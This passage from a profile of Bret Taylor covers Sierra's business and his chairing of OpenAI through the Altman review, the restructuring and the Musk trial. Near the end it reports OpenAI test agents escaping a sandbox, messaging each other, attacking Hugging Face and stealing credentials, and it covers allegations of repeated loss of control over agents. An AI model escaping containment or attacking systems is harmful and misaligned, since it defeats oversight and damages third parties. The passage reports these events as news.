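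Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions and contracts. It differs from the revenue in audited accounts, and it leaves out costs, so it doesn't show whether Sierra makes a profit. Taylor argued in the Sources interview that Sierra's figure means more than those of many AI start-ups, which multiply a good month's revenue by 12. Year-long contracts are firmer evidence than one good month. Even so, investors in the November round valued Sierra at about 75 times its annual recurring revenue, which makes sense only if the company keeps growing very quickly.

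Sierra says almost half of the 50 largest American companies are customers. The American insurer Guardian will use Sierra's agents for about a million calls a year about dental benefits, according to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Competition is increasing, according to *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Zendesk, an established seller of customer-service software, is also moving towards charging for outcomes, and in June 2026 Taylor's former employer Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, which makes customer-support AI, for $3.6 billion.

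### Taylor on bubbles, websites and jobs

Taylor told The Verge in September 2025 that AI would transform the economy and was also a bubble in which many people would lose money. In an interview that month, summarized in TBPN Digest (2025), he said some companies were spending heavily to train their own models for the sake of their brand when customers did not need them. He also said that rapid early growth was only loosely related to a company's chance of becoming very large.

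Taylor sounded more confident in November 2026. He and Bavor acknowledged fears that AI investment would not earn an adequate return, but wrote that "our experience tells a different story", because some of the oldest and most regulated companies were adopting AI fastest. This was a change of emphasis more than a clear reversal, since they did not say that every AI investment would pay off. Their argument also does not fully answer fears of a bubble, because banks and insurers can find AI useful while investors pay too much for the companies that sell it, as happened with the internet in the 1990s. Taylor and Bavor were announcing a funding round, which gave them an obvious interest in optimism.

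Taylor's view of websites has changed less. He and Bavor say they founded Sierra in the belief that an agent would become every company's "digital front door", the place where customers go first. They extended the idea to customers' own agents in October 2026, when Sierra and Meta announced the Personal Agent Protocol, a shared set of rules for how a person's AI agent deals with a business. Version 1.0 followed on 13 November. It works with Meta's agent, Muse, and for every merchant on Shopify, an online-shopping company on whose board Taylor sits. If the protocol succeeds, a customer could exchange those shoes without visiting the shop's website or talking to its agent.

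The main objection to AI agents is that they may not behave the same way every time, as a button on a website does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the usual failures in customer service as wrong information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests. An agent seems most useful when a customer would struggle to find the right page, and least useful when one click already works.

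Taylor has talked more about programmers' jobs than about those of call-centre workers. He said on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025 that a computer science degree was still very valuable, because it teaches people to think about whole systems as well as write code. By November 2026 he and Bavor were describing a Silicon Valley where AI already did the coding. They listed efficiency among the benefits for Sierra's clients but did not discuss the staff who used to answer the calls. Cheaper service might lead companies to help more customers instead of cutting staff, but under outcome pricing Sierra earns money for work that clients would otherwise pay people to do.

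### Running Sierra while chairing OpenAI

Taylor had been building Sierra for nine months when he became OpenAI's chair in November 2023. At Sierra's launch, Robison asked him whether the two roles conflicted (*OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*, 2024). The investor Reid Hoffman had left OpenAI's board the year before to avoid the appearance of a conflict with other AI start-ups. Taylor said he saw no inherent conflict, because his work at OpenAI was governance, not daily operations, and Sierra made a product for businesses instead of trying to build AI that could do most human tasks. He promised to recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap".

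Sierra was buying OpenAI's models at the time. "We're customers with OpenAI in addition to a number of others," Taylor told Robison. Sierra's later description of its models does not name the suppliers, so it is unclear how much it spends with OpenAI now. Sierra can switch suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them, but a customer still has an interest in what OpenAI charges and which models it offers.

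Sierra's and OpenAI's products have become more similar since 2024. OpenAI introduced a tool for automating business tasks in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows*, 2026). In September it launched agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers (Riley, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). Neither is a direct substitute for Sierra's customer-service product, but both companies now sell agents to businesses, and OpenAI's agents could use the protocol that Sierra is developing with Meta, an OpenAI competitor. Taylor's 2024 distinction between the two businesses is therefore weaker now, and more of OpenAI's decisions could fall under his pledge.

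Taylor's promise to recuse himself is on record, but it is unclear how often he has done so, and examples are not well documented. Boards seldom publish who left the room for a given discussion, so the lack of public examples does not mean he has broken the promise.

Sierra and OpenAI are also linked through BNY, an American bank. Its chief executive, Robin Vince, joined the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in July 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Taylor chairs both boards. Four months later, he and Bavor named BNY among the businesses that Sierra works with. They did not say whether that work began before or after Vince's appointment.

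## Chairing OpenAI, 2023–2026

### Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can outperform people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. It added a business arm in 2019 to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's directors kept control. Taylor's board at Twitter had owed its duties to the company and its shareholders, whereas OpenAI's charter reads, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes this line alongside similar pledges from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

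On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later accused him of withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes lying outright. According to Fortune (2024), she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Most employees and OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, backed Altman, and within five days the two sides agreed that he would return under a new board. Fortune (2023) reported that the new board's first members were Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and was the only director to stay on. Taylor came from outside the company, and Altman thanked him and three others for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis.

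Altman and Taylor wrote to the staff a week later. Taylor promised a larger board, a review of what had happened, and a governance structure that customers and employees could trust. Altman did not get his board seat back until the review was over.

### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers made up the committee that oversaw the review. In December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the old board, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the old directors had acted within their powers, but in a hurry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

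Taylor announced that the board had unanimously found Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to be "the right leaders for OpenAI". He also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. Altman rejoined the board, which also added three new directors. The board tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

OpenAI did not release the full report, as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted. There may have been no report to release, since Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, reported that the review never produced a written one. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had accurately described its reasons for dismissing Altman. That confirms what the directors believed about his candour, but the summary does not state whether they were right.

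Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, renewed their accusations in The Economist in May 2024 and argued that OpenAI could not be trusted to govern itself. Taylor and Summers relied on the review in their reply, as The Decoder reported. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They also wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. This explains why the launch might have seemed too minor to mention, but it does not contradict Toner's account of how the board found out. Taylor's board agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

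### The safety committee

That same month the board created a Safety and Security Committee, with Taylor as chair and Altman among its members. OpenAI had just disbanded the team that worked on controlling very advanced AI. Jan Leike, who co-led it, had resigned and publicly complained that safety had taken a back seat to products. The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices. Altman's membership was an obvious weakness, because he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

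In September 2024 the board made the committee an independent oversight body with the power to delay a model's release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Altman and Taylor left. Altman left because the committee was meant to be independent. OpenAI gave no separate reason for Taylor's exit in its announcement. He was not an OpenAI employee, but Sierra was a customer and might want a product that the committee was holding back. This can't be the whole explanation, since D'Angelo's company was also a customer and he stayed on the committee.

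### From the first plan to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's business arm capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. In December 2024 the board proposed turning this arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would give up control of the business in return for a large shareholding, and would fund charitable work in areas such as health and education. Taylor's board argued that OpenAI needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that people investing that much wanted ordinary shares. This was a good reason to change the shares but a weak reason to end nonprofit control, since OpenAI later succeeded in raising money with the nonprofit still in control.

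In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, which was part of the group. He was already suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that if OpenAI was going to become a fully for-profit company, the nonprofit deserved fair payment for the control it was losing. Musk told the court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI abandoned the conversion.

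The board rejected the bid unanimously within days. Taylor said OpenAI was "not for sale" and called the offer Musk's "latest attempt to disrupt his competition". The directors were freer to refuse than Twitter's had been, because a nonprofit has no shareholders owed the best price. But Toberoff had a point, because the nonprofit was going to give up control to someone under the December plan, and what it got in return could now be compared with a public offer.

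In May 2025 the board dropped the most disputed part of its plan, which was to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The business would still become a public benefit corporation. Taylor said the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both officials supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the conversion, so it is hard to tell how far the board had changed its mind and how far it was avoiding a court case it might lose.

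OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the business, OpenAI Group, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. Taylor argued that the nonprofit had kept control and gained a direct route to large resources, which would grow with the business. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the original plan, calculates that if all of that money went into new shares, the Foundation now owns 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

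The two attorneys general did not object, but they attached conditions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes them as concessions won through extensive negotiation. These are the ones that bear most on Taylor's job:

- When OpenAI Group's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
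- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can halt the release of a model. Its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can observe that board's meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more director had to sit on the Foundation's board alone.
- OpenAI Group must supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and must report publicly on its progress towards the mission every year.
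- The Foundation must give written approval before OpenAI Group changes its mission, sells major assets or creates new stock with votes on directors.

This is strong formal control for an owner with about a quarter of the shares, but most of the people who exercise it for the Foundation also direct the business.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves at a charity's expense, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's trial lawyer, William Savitt, had represented Twitter against Musk in 2022.

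Taylor testified on 11 and 12 May. He said that Musk's 2025 bid had felt "contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit", because Musk was asking a court to protect a charity's assets from private interests while his own group of investors tried to buy them. The contradiction is real but smaller than Taylor made it sound. Someone who wants a charity to keep its assets can consistently want it to get a high price if it is going to lose them anyway, and Musk had offered to drop the bid if OpenAI stayed as it was. This reasoning does not easily explain why the buyers should include OpenAI's competitor.

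Taylor was also asked whether OpenAI's nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and indicated that it did not. He said that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The coalition Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety at the corporation. It accepts that the nonprofit need not do safety research itself, so Taylor's answer was defensible as a description of who employs the researchers. But it was incomplete about who is responsible for safety, especially coming from the chair of both boards.

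Kolter testified that the safety committee had formally asked for models to be delayed twice, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said he had met no resistance. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers, though he did not say which models were involved or what was wrong with them.

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The law gives a person a limited time to sue after he learns of a harm or should have learned of it. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI argued any harm predated 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

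The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and did not decide Musk's allegations. Their decision removed an immediate threat to the restructuring, but it did not establish that the restructuring was right or that OpenAI's leaders had honored their commitments to the charity. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has done so.

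### Is the nonprofit in control?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation inside a closed test environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. On 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack publicly.

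Directors may consider only the mission when making decisions like these. Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's record that September and asked whether the safety committee had known about the earlier warnings. There is no public answer. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. The company also paused some work on Astra, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, until it could meet stricter security standards.

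The coalition graded OpenAI on 20 conditions. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, largely because no public information suggested otherwise. It called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The other four were undecided or only partly met.

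Taylor's March 2026 *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* deals mostly with grants. He wrote that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, part of it from a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. He announced heads for those programmes, a finance chief and an operations director, and said the board was looking for an executive director. He did not name anyone whose job was to help the safety committee oversee the business. The coalition found no public sign of such staff either, and the committee's members are part-time directors. The committee may have staff who have not been announced, but OpenAI could easily settle the matter by saying so.

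The criticism about independence applies to Taylor personally. The board easily meets the requirement under a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only director who is an OpenAI manager. But the coalition counted six of the ten Foundation directors, including Taylor, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring, points out that Sierra is also an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". Taylor's promise to recuse himself covers individual decisions, but it does less to address a general interest in OpenAI's commercial success, which he shares with several colleagues.

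### New directors and a possible share listing

David Vélez, the founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July 2026. Both of their companies are OpenAI customers. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served "more businesses and people around the world". Dina saw the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public.

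OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. Days later, news emerged that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, their data and children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors, but it would bring in many more shareholders with an interest in profit. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm in writing that this power and the safety committee's rights will survive a listing.

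In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Until 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and he later worked on AI safety for the US government. He joined the safety committee and is an observer rather than a member of OpenAI Group's board, so his appointment met the condition for a second director who doesn't sit on both boards, about six weeks before the deadline. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both.

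Taylor said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that Christiano's work was "focused on the hardest questions posed by increasingly capable systems" and that he would strengthen the board's oversight, a statement also carried in Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Christiano was much blunter in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), where he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Taylor deserves some credit for bringing such a critic onto the board, though two separate directors out of eleven can easily be outvoted.

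California has since sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, obstructed the investigation, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To show how urgent the danger is, the complaint quotes a warning identical to a sentence in Christiano's statement. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Taylor remains chair of both organisations.
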